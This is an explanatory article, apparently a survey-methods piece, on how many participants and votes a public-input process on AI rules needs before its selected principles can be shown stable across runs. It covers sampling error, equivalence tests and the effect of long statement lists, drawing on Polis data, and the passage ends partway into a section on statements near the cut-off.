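# How many participants a public-input process on AI behavior needs to show a stable result

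## Public-input processes on AI behavior and the sampling ideas needed to judge them

In a public-input process on AI behavior, an AI developer, or a group working with one, asks members of the public which rules an AI system should follow and uses the answers to write or revise those rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fine-tuned an experimental model on principles that about a thousand American adults had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) announced changes to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, after a survey of about the same size. In both cases the participants stood in for a much larger public, which raises the question of whether another thousand people would have given the AI the same rules.

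Whether a result is stable depends more on how many votes each proposed rule receives than on the total number of participants, because each participant usually votes on only a small share of the proposals.

### From a sample of people to a set of principles

The organizers begin by recruiting a sample, often through a survey company that fills quotas for age, income and region. They write a few seed statements, which are short proposed rules that show participants what a usable proposal looks like. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on these statements and can add their own. Moderators then remove duplicates, nonsense and proposals outside the task to produce the statement list. When voting closes, the organizers score each statement and apply a selection rule, such as keeping those above a cut-off score. They merge selected statements that express the same idea and reword the results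 as principles that a training procedure can use. In Anthropic's case, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 consultations on Polis, the open-source platform that handled the voting in Anthropic's experiment. Governments including those of Taiwan and Finland have also used it. In the 64 consultations where participants faced a long and growing list of statements, moderators rejected 14,310 of the 31,948 submitted, or about 45%.

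Polis, described in a 2021 paper by its developers Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, shows participants one statement at a time. After each vote, the server picks the next statement semi-randomly. According to *Comment Routing*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the platform, the server favors statements that are new, seem likely to foster consensus, or help predict where a participant falls in the range of opinion. A program also places people with similar votes near one another and sorts them into two to five opinion groups. The organizers can then see what the whole crowd supports and what divides the groups.

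The routing spreads votes unevenly across statements. Gelauff reconstructed the priority formula from the source code and found that, after ten votes, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar statement with ten disagreements. A few early passes can also keep a statement's priority low for a long time. A software bug disabled this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026, so a consultation run during that period would have distributed its votes differently from an otherwise identical one run outside it.

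### The running example: a table that is 88% empty

An invented process makes the arithmetic concrete. It has 1,000 participants and 250 statements, and each participant casts 30 votes. The votes per statement are then

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 30}{250} = 120.$$

One can picture the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the name "will matrix" for tables of this kind. Here the table has 250,000 cells and the participants fill 30,000 of them, or 12%. A corner of it might look like this:

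| | Stmt 1 | Stmt 2 | Stmt 3 | Stmt 4 | Stmt 5 | Stmt 6 | Stmt 7 | Stmt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | | agree | | | | | | |
| Person 2 | | | | | | disagree | | |
| Person 3 | agree | | | | | | | |
| Person 4 | | | | pass | | | | agree |
| Person 5 | | | | | | | | |

If the server assigns statements at random, only about 14 of the 1,000 participants will have voted on both statements in any given pair. Comparing the votes on two statements therefore mostly means comparing the votes of different people.

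The example is fairly optimistic. Across Gelauff's 119 consultations, the medians were 32.5 votes per participant but only 78.9 votes per statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) cites Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing, where participants submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of 10.57 of them, or about 5% of the possible votes.

The assumption that every participant casts thirty votes is also idealized. In the Polis datasets used in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), often up to a third of voters responded to only one statement, frequently their own, while a few voted on hundreds. Organizers can reduce this unevenness by requiring a minimum number of votes, as the organizers of Anthropic's process did. But even with an average of 120 votes per statement, some statements can have far fewer,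 such as those submitted near the end, when few people are left to vote.

### Sampling error on one statement

Suppose that 80% of the population would vote agree on a certain statement. A run that collects 120 votes on it will seldom find exactly 96 agreements. One run might find 91 (76%) and another 101 (84%), though nobody has changed their mind and nobody has made a mistake. This gap between the share in the sample and the share in the population is *sampling error*, and the *standard error* measures its typical size. For a share $p$ and $n$ votes from a simple random sample it is

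$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{120}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 percentage points. About two runs in three land within one standard error of the true 80%, and about 95 in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors, between 73% and 87%.

The $n$ in the formula is the number of votes on the statement, not the number of participants in the process. If all 1,000 people had voted on the statement, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many votes.

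Population size does not appear in the formula, as long as the sample is a small part of the population. The Computational Democracy Project is right on this point when it describes its largest conversation, a German one with over 33,000 participants and nearly 2,000,000 votes on 1,000 comments, as more than enough scale for any population "with random sampling". An average of 2,000 votes per comment would bring the standard error of the 80% statement below one percentage point. But the participants were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing movement asking what it should stand for, so despite their number they were not a random sample of Germans.

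Organizers do not know that the true share is 80%, so they estimate it from the votes. A run with 96 agreements out of 120 gives an estimate of 80% and a 95% *confidence interval* of roughly 73% to 87%. The 95% means that intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of 100 runs. newDemocracy (2021), an Australian organization that convenes citizens' juries, gives the example of an opinion poll, in which 52% with an interval of three points means somewhere from 49% to 55%. A poll needs about a thousand people answering the same question to be that precise. In the running example, a thousand people took part, but an evenly divided statement with 120 votes has an interval of plus or minus nine points.

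A 95% confidence interval from one run doesn't forecast the next run's result, which will fall outside it about one time in six because the second run has its own sampling error. For the 80% statement, two runs with 120 votes each will differ by more than ten percentage points about one time in twenty.

Organizers often want a yes or no rather than a range. Suppose they want to announce that more than 70% of the population supports the statement. They set a threshold that a statement with exactly 70% support would reach at most 5% of the time, which for 120 votes is 93 agreements. If a statement with only 70% support reaches it anyway, the announcement is a *false positive*. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test confirms the claim when the claim is true. For the statement with 80% support, the power is about 79%, so roughly one run in five would fail to confirm the claim. To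 claim more than 75% support, the organizers would need 99 agreements, and the power would drop to about 29% because true support is only five points above the claimed level.

### Why a second run may differ

A second run can produce a different result because it has different participants or statements, because the same people answer differently, or because the organizers analyze the votes another way. Adding participants reduces only the variation that comes from having different participants.

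That variation is the sampling error just described, and it includes chance differences in who sees which statements. Even if the same 1,000 people returned with the same opinions, a new random draw of 30 statements per person would give each statement a different set of 120 voters.

The result of a public-input process can also depend on which statements participants submit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 process in which 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. The list had 136 statements, 44 of them from participants, and all of the top five came from those 44 (Citizens Foundation, 2023). Another thousand people would have written different statements, so the same five would have been very unlikely to win word for word. The same ideas might have won in different words, but a single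 run cannot show whether they would have. Adding participants does not remove the problem, because a larger group is more likely to mention every common idea but also submits more statements that compete for votes.

Individual people's opinions can also change over time. OpenAI paid ten teams to test democratic methods for setting AI rules, and its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". Some of that movement may have come from changes in who answered. When people waver between agree and pass independently of one another, their changes largely cancel out, and the standard error already allows for them. But if a widely reported AI accident pushes most people in the same direction, the result will shift even with a million participants.

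Analysis choices can change the result even when the votes stay the same. Polis builds each grouping of participants on the previous one, but Gelauff recomputed the number of opinion groups from scratch using the final votes of 112 consultations. The recomputed number matched the reported one in only 70 of them, though Gelauff does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a scoring method, merging similar statements and rewording statements into principles all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning decisions that another competent team could have made differently.

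When AI models do part of the work, the choice of model can also affect the result. OpenAI notes that proposals from its automated procedure can change with the underlying model. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speak for simulated people in 5,947 discussions about dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. Agents pulled the final budget closer to the wishes of the person they represented when they spoke later or were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. The model behind the agent also made a difference. The size of these effects may not carry over to real people, but recruiting more participants would not by itself remove this kind of dependence.

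### Stable, representative, wise and legitimate results

A result is stable if a new run would reproduce it within a tolerance fixed in advance, with a stated probability. A stable result can still misrepresent the public. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater support for how AI models behave. Recruiting ten thousand more people from the same source would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the skew. A representative group can also give an unstable result. newDemocracy aims for juries of 35 to 43 people in which members of the public can recognize "people like me". Such a jury may match the population well in age, region and background, but an estimate from 40 randomly chosen jurors has a standard error of more than six percentage points on the 80% statement.

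People can agree reliably on something they have barely considered, so a stable result may still be unwise. Revel and Pénigaud describe ordinary polls as collections of readily available opinions that participants have neither examined nor defended to anyone. They contrast these with deliberative polls, where people first learn about the issue and debate it. OpenAI concedes that its own participants judged behaviors in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and repeating the survey would not fix that weakness.

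Sample size does not give a result legitimacy, the right to bind anyone, either. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, and that the outputs of such tools should guide a public's thinking rather than decide for it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly selected citizens train for three months and then choose three AI constitutions. A developer would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. A hundred people are too few for a precise estimate of public opinion, and a second council might well choose differently. The proposal bases its claim to authority on random selection, preparation and a formal mandate.

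Some rules for AI don't claim to represent the public. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted in the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) that the company has been open about the document not being a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed". The number of reviewers may affect the document's quality, but the document contains no estimate of public opinion that a second sample could confirm.

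## Stating the stability claim and counting the votes each statement needs

Before organizers can calculate how many participants they need, they have to say what result a second run should reproduce. Public announcements can be vague about this. OpenAI announced that the people it surveyed "largely agree" with its Model Spec, but "largely" has no numerical threshold, so a second survey with agreement ten points lower could count as confirmation or failure. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded from its June 2023 process that people are more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. Testing this on another thousand people would first require deciding which statements count as governance and how far they must rank above the others.

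### Four claims about a second run

Organizers might claim that a second run would produce the same top statement, a selected set that overlaps the first by at least a stated amount, support for each statement within a tolerance of the first run's, or the same full ranking. These claims are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

A statement will reliably come first again only if its lead over the runner-up is large compared with the sampling error. Scores far down the list can be quite inaccurate without changing the winner. Suppose that in the running example the leader has 92% support in the population and the runner-up has 88%. With 120 votes on each, the leader finishes ahead in about 85% of runs. Two runs then name the same winner only about three times in four, even if no third statement ever comes first. A claim about a top five, like the one Citizens Foundation reported for the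 2023 process, depends in the same way on the gap between fifth and sixth place.

Most processes that write principles for an AI system need to select a set of statements, not just a single winner. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a consensus score of 0.723. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, measure the robustness of an outcome by the smallest number of votes that would have to change for the winning set to change. By that measure, a selected set is only as robust as the statement closest to the cut-off. A list of 250 statements almost always has one very close to it, so a second run is unlikely to select exactly the same statements.

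The claim must therefore specify an overlap, for example that at least 90% of the statements selected in one run would be selected in the next. Some overlap arises by chance: two random picks of 100 statements out of 250 share 40 on average. How much the sets differ depends on how many statements lie near the cut-off. Suppose the rule is to keep statements with at least 70% agreement, and 40 of the 250 have true support within three points of that cut-off. With 120 votes per run, each of these statements has between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of passing in one run and failing in the other, so the organizers should expect this to happen to about 13 to 20 of the 40.

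A claim about support is more informative. If organizers tell the public that 80% of people want a certain rule, they imply that a second run would find support close to 80%, whether or not the rule is near the cut-off. If every statement's score stays within five points from one run to the next, only statements within five points of the cut-off can enter or leave the selected set, and a leader more than ten points ahead will lead again. The claims don't form a strict order from weak to strong, though, because two statements tied for first place can swap positions in every other run while their support barely changes.

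A repeated run can't be expected to reproduce the full ranking of a list this long. If every statement has exactly 120 votes, there are only 121 possible agreement counts for 250 statements, so many must tie. More votes would break the ties without making the order reliable. If true support ran in even steps from 40% to 95%, neighbors in the ranking would be about 0.2 points apart, while the standard error for a statement with 80% support is 3.7 points. To put just one such pair in the right order in 95% of runs, the organizers would need about 180,000 votes on each statement, or 1.5 million participants. Some studies of rankings instead estimate the *stable ranking probability*, the chance that a repeated run gives the same order, but that requires pilot data.

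### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of stability

Suppose the organizers run the process twice. In the first run, 96 of 120 voters (80%) agree with a statement, and in the second, 90 of 120 (75%) do. The difference is not statistically significant on a standard test, so the organizers announce that the result is stable.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A difference test starts from the assumption that true support was the same in both runs, where true support means the share a run would find if it could collect unlimited votes from the same source, with the same wording, in the same week. The test rejects that assumption only when the observed gap is too large to put down to chance. At 80% support the standard error of the gap between two runs is

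$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{120}+\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{120}} \approx 0.0516,$$

or 5.2 points, so a gap has to exceed about ten points before it counts as significant. For the test to have 80% power, the true difference has to be larger still:

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.0516 \approx 0.145,$$

or a little over 14 points. (This takes the sampling error at 80% support for both runs. The more exact figure is about 16 points for a fall and 12 or 13 for a rise, because sampling error grows as support approaches an even split.) If support really had fallen from 80% to 70%, the organizers would have missed it more than half the time.

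Collecting fewer votes makes the test easier to pass, which gives an organizer who wants reassurance a reason to recruit very few people. With 30 votes per run, even a 20-point gap is not significant. A very large process can fail the test over a small difference. If each run collects 10,000 votes on the statement, the difference between 80% and 78% is clearly significant, though few people would call it a different result.

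The mistake is common in other fields too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles published in one psychology journal up to August 2016, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, says that around half of research papers misreport nonsignificant results as showing no effect. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, describe the same error in audits of medical AI, where auditors call a model fair because they found no significant difference in its performance between two groups of patients. One of their examples is a model that detects a lung cancer mutation. Only 6% of the 1,465 patients had Asian ancestry, which left little or no chance of showing that the model detects the mutation equally well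 in both groups, even if it does.

### Testing for equivalence

In an *equivalence test* the burden of proof lies on the organizers who claim stability. They begin by assuming that true support in the two runs differs by at least the tolerance, and they may claim stability only if the votes allow them to reject that assumption. The usual method, which Lakens sets out, consists of two one-sided tests. For a tolerance of five points:

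1. The organizers test whether they can reject the possibility that the first run's true support is five or more points higher than the second's.
2. They test whether they can reject the possibility that it is five or more points lower.
3. If they can reject both, each at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is smaller than five points.

For example, if 1,100 people vote on the same statement in each of two runs, and 880 agree in the first (80%) and 858 in the second (78%), the observed difference is two percentage points, with a standard error of 1.74 points. The upper limit of +5 is 1.73 standard errors above the observed difference, and the lower limit of −5 is 4.03 below it. Both distances exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the organizers can claim stability within five points.

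The organizers can get the same answer more quickly by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies inside the tolerance. Here the interval runs from −0.9 to +4.9 points, which only just fits. It is 90% rather than the customary 95% because each of the one-sided tests leaves out 5% at its own end.

For the two small runs with 96 and 90 agreements, the 90% interval is about −4 to +14 points. It includes zero, which is why the difference test found no significant result, but it also includes differences well above a tolerance of five or ten points. The organizers have shown neither a difference nor stability. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a similar case. The heart rates of two small groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data were too sparse to rule out a difference of more than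 three beats per minute. With many more measurements and the same limits, the groups met the test for equivalence.

Organizers have to fix the tolerance before they see the votes, because otherwise they can widen it until the interval fits. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a particular limit use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. This would be far too loose for a public-input process. With 120 votes per statement, it gives a tolerance of about 15 points, so 80% support in one run and 66% in the next would count as the same result. The calculations below take the tolerance as given.

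### How many votes a tolerance requires

The sample-size formula follows from the test. Let $n$ be the number of votes on the statement in each run, $p$ its true support and $t$ the tolerance. The standard error of the difference between the runs is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

To pass both one-sided tests, the observed difference has to stay at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors inside each limit, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the organizers accept. For 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. If true support is the same in both runs, the observed difference will scatter around zero and can miss on either side. The organizers therefore split the acceptable risk of a miss, $\beta$, into two halves. For 80% power $\beta$ is 20%, each half is 10%, and $z_{\beta/2}$ is 1.282. The tolerance has to leave room for both distances:

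$$t = (z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2}) \times SE.$$

Squaring this and solving for $n$ gives the votes per statement per run:

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{t^2}.$$

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, uses the same formula with percentages in place of proportions. For a statement with 80% support and a tolerance of five points,

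$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.645+1.282)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}097.$$

In the running example, the organizers therefore need $1{,}097 \times 250 / 30$, or about 9,100 participants per run. With a tolerance of ten points, they need 275 votes per statement and about 2,300 participants. The formula gives the same result as a worked example from UC Davis Health, in which a trial with an 85% success rate and a margin of ten points needs 219 patients per group.

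The number of votes grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many votes:

| Tolerance | Votes at 50% support | Votes at 80% support | Votes at 90% support | Participants per run at 80% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 108 | 69 | 39 | 600 |
| 10 points | 429 | 275 | 155 | 2,300 |
| 5 points | 1,713 | 1,097 | 617 | 9,100 |
| 2.5 points | 6,852 | 4,385 | 2,467 | 36,500 |

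The smallest entries are rough, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly when few people disagree. The level of support matters much less than the tolerance. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) notes that the required sample grows as the proportions approach one half. Compared with a statement that has 80% support, one that splits the public evenly needs 56% more votes, and one with 90% support needs 44% fewer. Organizers don't know the support in advance, so a cautious plan assumes 50%, which requires about 14,300 participants at a tolerance of five points. If they care mainly about statements near a cut-off of 70%, they can plan for 70% support and about 12,000 participants.

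All of these figures are for one run and a single statement. The test requires two runs, or about 18,300 participants in total for the five-point tolerance at 80% support. Requiring all 250 statements to pass together takes even more votes.

In the running example, two runs with 120 votes per statement have no realistic chance of showing stability within five points. The 90% interval extends 8.5 points either side of the observed difference, so it would cross the five-point limits even if both runs found exactly 80% support. With a ten-point tolerance, a statement could pass, but even a perfectly stable one would do so less than a quarter of the time. At 80% support, passing the five-point test requires at least about 350 votes per statement, or 2,900 participants per run, however closely the two runs agree.

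A large second run cannot make up for a small first one. Suppose the organizers have finished a run with 120 votes per statement and then ask the entire country. The second result then has no sampling error, but the first still has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 90% interval for the difference extends six points either way. That is too wide to show stability within five points. The narrowest tolerance they could show with 80% power is nearly 11 points.

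The formula also assumes that true support is exactly the same in both runs, which is optimistic. A different recruitment source or an intervening news story could easily shift it by a point or two. If true support is 80% in one run and 78% in the other, the difference uses up two points of the five-point margin, and the power of a test with 1,097 votes per run falls from 80% to about 53%. For this case, a more general formula, which Zarathu uses in an online calculator, gives about 3,200 votes per run. That is somewhat cautious, because the formula splits the risk of a miss between both limits of the margin when the true difference is close to only one, and about 2,300 votes per run would be enough. With a true difference of four points, that number rises to around 21,000. *Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary research institute NIVEDI, identifies this steep increase as the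 point where optimistic planning most often fails.

### Being stable and showing it

A process can be stable with fewer participants than are needed to show that it is stable. If two runs draw random samples from the same population, and true support for a statement is 80%, 492 votes per statement in each run are enough for the results to fall within five points of each other 95% of the time. Getting that many votes takes about 4,100 participants per run, less than half of the 9,100 needed for the five-point equivalence test. Two runs of 4,100 participants would pass that test only about a quarter of the time.

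The number organizers need depends on what they can justifiably assume. If they can rely on truly random samples, identical wording and a public that hasn't changed its mind, they can use probability theory to calculate how closely a second run would agree, and plan for 4,100. In practice, the participants come from survey panels and the second run takes place in a different month. The organizers then have to test whether true support stays within five points under those conditions, which requires the larger number.

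### The comparison with opinion polls

A public-input process can need 9,000 people, far more than a national poll, because each participant votes on only some of the statements. A poll of a country of hundreds of millions puts the same question to all of its roughly 1,000 respondents, while only 120 people vote on each statement in the running example. At 50% support, the margin of error is about three points for the poll and nine for the statement.

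Pollsters meet the same problem whenever they report on part of their sample. AAPOR's *Measuring Sub-Group Preferences* (2022), a guide for journalists from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses the example of a statewide poll of 1,000 adults that happened to include 120 African Americans. The margin of error is three points for the whole sample and nine for those 120. AAPOR advises against reporting on groups of fewer than 100 people without a compelling reason and expert advice. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists a margin of 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents and 8.5 points for the 230 Asian respondents. The people who vote on one statement in a public-input process are like such a subgroup, except that the routing of statements decides who belongs to it.

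Comparing two polls widens the margin further, since each has its own sampling error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* describes a candidate whose lead grows from five points in one poll to eight in the next. Each poll has a margin of three points for a candidate's support, but the margin for the change in the lead is eight points, so the true change could be anything from a five-point fall to an eleven-point rise. Pew concludes that almost any two polls on their own are not enough to measure a change in a race.

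The objection is partly right when everyone answers the same question. Two polls that each asked 1,000 people about one statement with 80% support could show stability within 5.2 points, nearly the tolerance that requires 9,100 participants in the running example. At 50% support, they could show stability within 6.5 points. A thousand people are therefore a respectable sample for one statement, provided they are chosen nearly at random. ABC News restricts its formula for sampling error to probability samples, and PBS notes in a guide to polls that opt-in online polls may not state a margin of error.

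### Near ties and wide margins

Organizers who claim only that the same statements would be selected don't need every score to be accurate. They need each score to fall on the right side of the cut-off, and how many votes that takes depends on the margin. The following figures are for a cut-off of 70% agreement and a statement that should land on the correct side in 95% of runs:

| True support | Margin | Votes on the statement | Participants in the running example |
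|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 44 | 370 |
| 75% | 5 points | 203 | 1,700 |
| 71% | 1 point | 5,571 | 46,000 |
| 70.1% | 0.1 points | 567,000 | 4.7 million |

Two runs of the stated size would produce the same verdict on the statement about 90% of the time. For a statement with 80% support, the 120 votes of the running example are more than enough. The organizers can be confident that it would be selected again, even if they can't say whether its score would be 75% or 85%. But a statement with true support between about 63% and 76% would get the wrong verdict in more than one run in twenty.

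A statement with exactly 70% support will score above the cut-off in about half of all runs and below it in the other half, whether the organizers collect a hundred votes or a million. For any sample smaller than the whole population, selection is little better than a coin toss when support is close enough to the cut-off. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) make the same point about predicting an election winner from a sample of ballots in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*. If changing one ballot would change the winner, the only safe method is to count them all, because a sample might miss the deciding one.

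To get round this, Bhattacharyya and Dey assume that the winner is ahead by a minimum margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner, and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of naming the wrong one. For all the usual voting rules, the required sample grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Population size again does not affect the number of votes needed. Because $\delta$ is inside a logarithm, extra certainty requires fairly few additional votes. For the statement with 80% support in the table, reducing the risk of a wrong verdict from 5% to 1% raises the requirement from 44 votes to 87. A narrower margin requires many more votes, as the step from 75% to 71% support shows. Bhattacharyya and Dey also assume that every sampled voter fills in a complete ballot, so their results correspond to votes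 per statement in a public-input process rather than to participants.

Organizers seldom know the margins before they start, and estimating them takes votes too. Dey and Narahari prove that a random sample of ballots can be used to estimate the winning margin. In an election where each person votes for one candidate, their formula requires about 6,400 sampled ballots to find the margin to within 10% of the total number of ballots with 99% certainty. (They give the number as 3,600, but by their own formula that provides only 90% certainty.) The formula has to cover every possible pattern of votes, so estimating a margin in practice will usually take far fewer ballots. But no such estimate can distinguish a one-vote margin from a tie. When statements finish very close to the cut-off, organizers can report that the vote did not settle the matter and then choose by another rule they announced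 beforehand.

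## How the number of statements raises the number of participants

The calculations so far cover one statement, or two statements with similar support. A longer list gives sampling error more chances to change the result, and it also means each participant votes on a smaller share of the list. The smaller share raises the number of participants needed far more than the extra chances of error do.

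### When everyone votes on everything

Bhattacharyya and Dey assume that each ballot covers every candidate, so adding candidates doesn't reduce the number of voters who judge each one. They assume nothing about the pattern of opinion except that the winner's margin is at least $\varepsilon$.

How fast the sample has to grow with the number of candidates, $m$, depends on the voting rule. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one favorite, it doesn't have to grow at all. Under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, it grows in proportion to

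$$\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The same holds for Borda voting, where voters rank all the candidates and higher places earn more points. For both rules, Bhattacharyya and Dey also prove that any method of predicting the winner from sampled ballots needs a sample that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The difference comes from how much support losing candidates can have. Plurality shares add up to 100%, so on a long ballot most candidates have tiny shares, which have small sampling errors. Under approval voting, 249 losing candidates could all have 85% support, and any of them might finish first by luck. Public-input processes work like approval voting because a participant can agree with any number of statements.

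The approval result has a short proof that also gives specific numbers. Let $g$ be the leader's margin over the runner-up, $n$ the number of votes on each statement, and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of naming the wrong leader.

1. If every statement's score in the sample is within $g/2$ of its true support, the leader still comes first.
2. Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on sampling error that holds at any level of support, says that one statement's score misses by $g/2$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-ng^2/2}$.
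3. The probability that at least one of the $m$ statements misses is therefore at most $2me^{-ng^2/2}$.

Setting this last expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2}{g^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For a margin of five points and a 5% risk of error, 20 statements need about 5,300 complete ballots and 250 statements need about 7,400, so a list more than twelve times as long needs only 38% more ballots. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) requires every score to be accurate to within a third of the margin instead of half. This replaces the 2 in the formula with 4.5 and raises the figure for 250 statements to about 16,600, but the growth with $m$ is the same.

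### When each person casts thirty votes

Nobody fills in a ballot of 250 statements. If each person casts 30 votes, the organizers need $n \times m/30$ participants to collect $n$ votes on every statement, and the length of the list now counts in full:

| Statements | Votes needed on each | Participants casting up to 30 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 60 | 6,200 | 12,500 |
| 120 | 6,800 | 27,100 |
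| 250 | 7,400 | 61,400 |
| 500 | 7,900 | 132,000 |

These figures are worst cases because Hoeffding's inequality allows for support near 50%, where sampling error is largest, and adding up the risks counts every other statement as a close rival. Suppose the leader has 90% support, one rival has 85%, and the rest are far behind. Then about 235 votes per statement would put the leader first in 95% of runs, which would take about 2,000 participants in the running example. If all 249 rivals had 85% support, it would take about 1,090 votes per statement and 9,100 participants. Organizers who know something about the scores can therefore plan for far fewer than 61,400 participants.

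### How people vote on longer lists

A long list of statements would require fewer extra participants if people voted more when they had more to vote on. To test whether they do, Gelauff searched the web for public mentions of real Polis conversations and downloaded the vote data that their organizers had left open. Removing duplicates and unusable files reduced 329 exports to 271 conversations. Gelauff then excluded more than half, mostly because they had fewer than 100 voters or no clear voting period. The remaining 119 contain about 6.5 million votes.

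The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The middle half of the conversations received between 51 and 120 votes per statement, so the running example, with 120, received more votes per statement than about three quarters of the conversations.

Among these conversations, those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per person. If that pattern holds for larger changes, doubling the number of statements raises votes per person by 14% and cuts votes per statement by 43%. The organizers would then need 75% more participants to keep the same number of votes per statement. With ten times as many statements, they would need about 6.5 times as many participants.

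In the same data, however, people cast more votes when the list of statements was shorter. In 48 conversations that Gelauff calls exhaustible, the typical participant voted on 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in 64 open-ended conversations, which had longer lists. The median number of votes in the first session was about 34 in the exhaustible conversations and 24 in the open-ended ones, and people spent about four minutes in both. Gelauff suggests that people may want to finish a list when the end is in sight.

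Neither pattern comes from an experiment. The organizers chose how many statements to admit, and conversations with long lists may also have differed in topic or audience. The running example assumes a fixed number of votes per person, which is a reasonable compromise between the two findings.

Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily make the results more precise when participants can add statements. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* reports that in Polis data the number of statements grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. At the running example's rate of one statement for every four people, 2,000 people would produce 500 statements, and each would still get 120 votes. To gain precision from a larger sample, the organizers have to cap the number of statements or stop accepting them at some point.

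### Passing the equivalence test on every statement

To show that support for one statement at 80% stays within five points, each run needs 1,097 votes, or about 9,100 participants in the running example. To claim that support for every statement on the list is stable, the organizers need all 250 to pass the test.

The organizers can test all 250 statements without setting a stricter threshold for each. Researchers who run many tests at once usually set one because every test is another chance of a false positive, but the organizers make the claim only if all 250 statements pass. If the claim is false, true support for at least one statement has moved by five points or more, and that statement has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. The chance that all 250 pass is therefore also at most 5%.

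This reasoning applies only to the claim about the whole list. If the organizers instead published each statement that passed individually, and 40 of the 250 had really moved by five points, about two of those 40 would be listed as stable by chance.

The cost of testing all the statements together is a loss of power. With 1,097 votes, a perfectly stable statement passes 80% of the time. If the statements pass or fail independently, the chance that all 250 pass is $0.8^{250}$, or about 6 in $10^{25}$. For the whole list to pass 80% of the time, each statement has to pass with probability

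$$0.8^{1/250} \approx 0.9991.$$

The acceptable risk of a miss on each statement, $\beta$, falls from 20% to 0.09%, and $z_{\beta/2}$ rises from 1.282 to 3.32. The formula for a single statement then gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1.645+3.32)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 3{,}160$$

votes per statement, or about 26,000 participants in each of the two runs.

Votes on different statements aren't fully independent, since the same people cast many of them, but this hardly affects the plan. Adding up the risks for the 250 statements, which is valid however they depend on one another, gives about 26,600 participants. Two other assumptions matter more. The calculation puts every statement at 80% support, but statements that divide the public more evenly need more votes. It also assumes that true support is the same in both runs, but a change of several points on a single statement can make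 the claim fail for the whole list.

### Statements crowded around the cut-off

A longer list usually has more statements near the cut-off, which makes it harder to support the weaker claim that a second run would select mostly the same statements.

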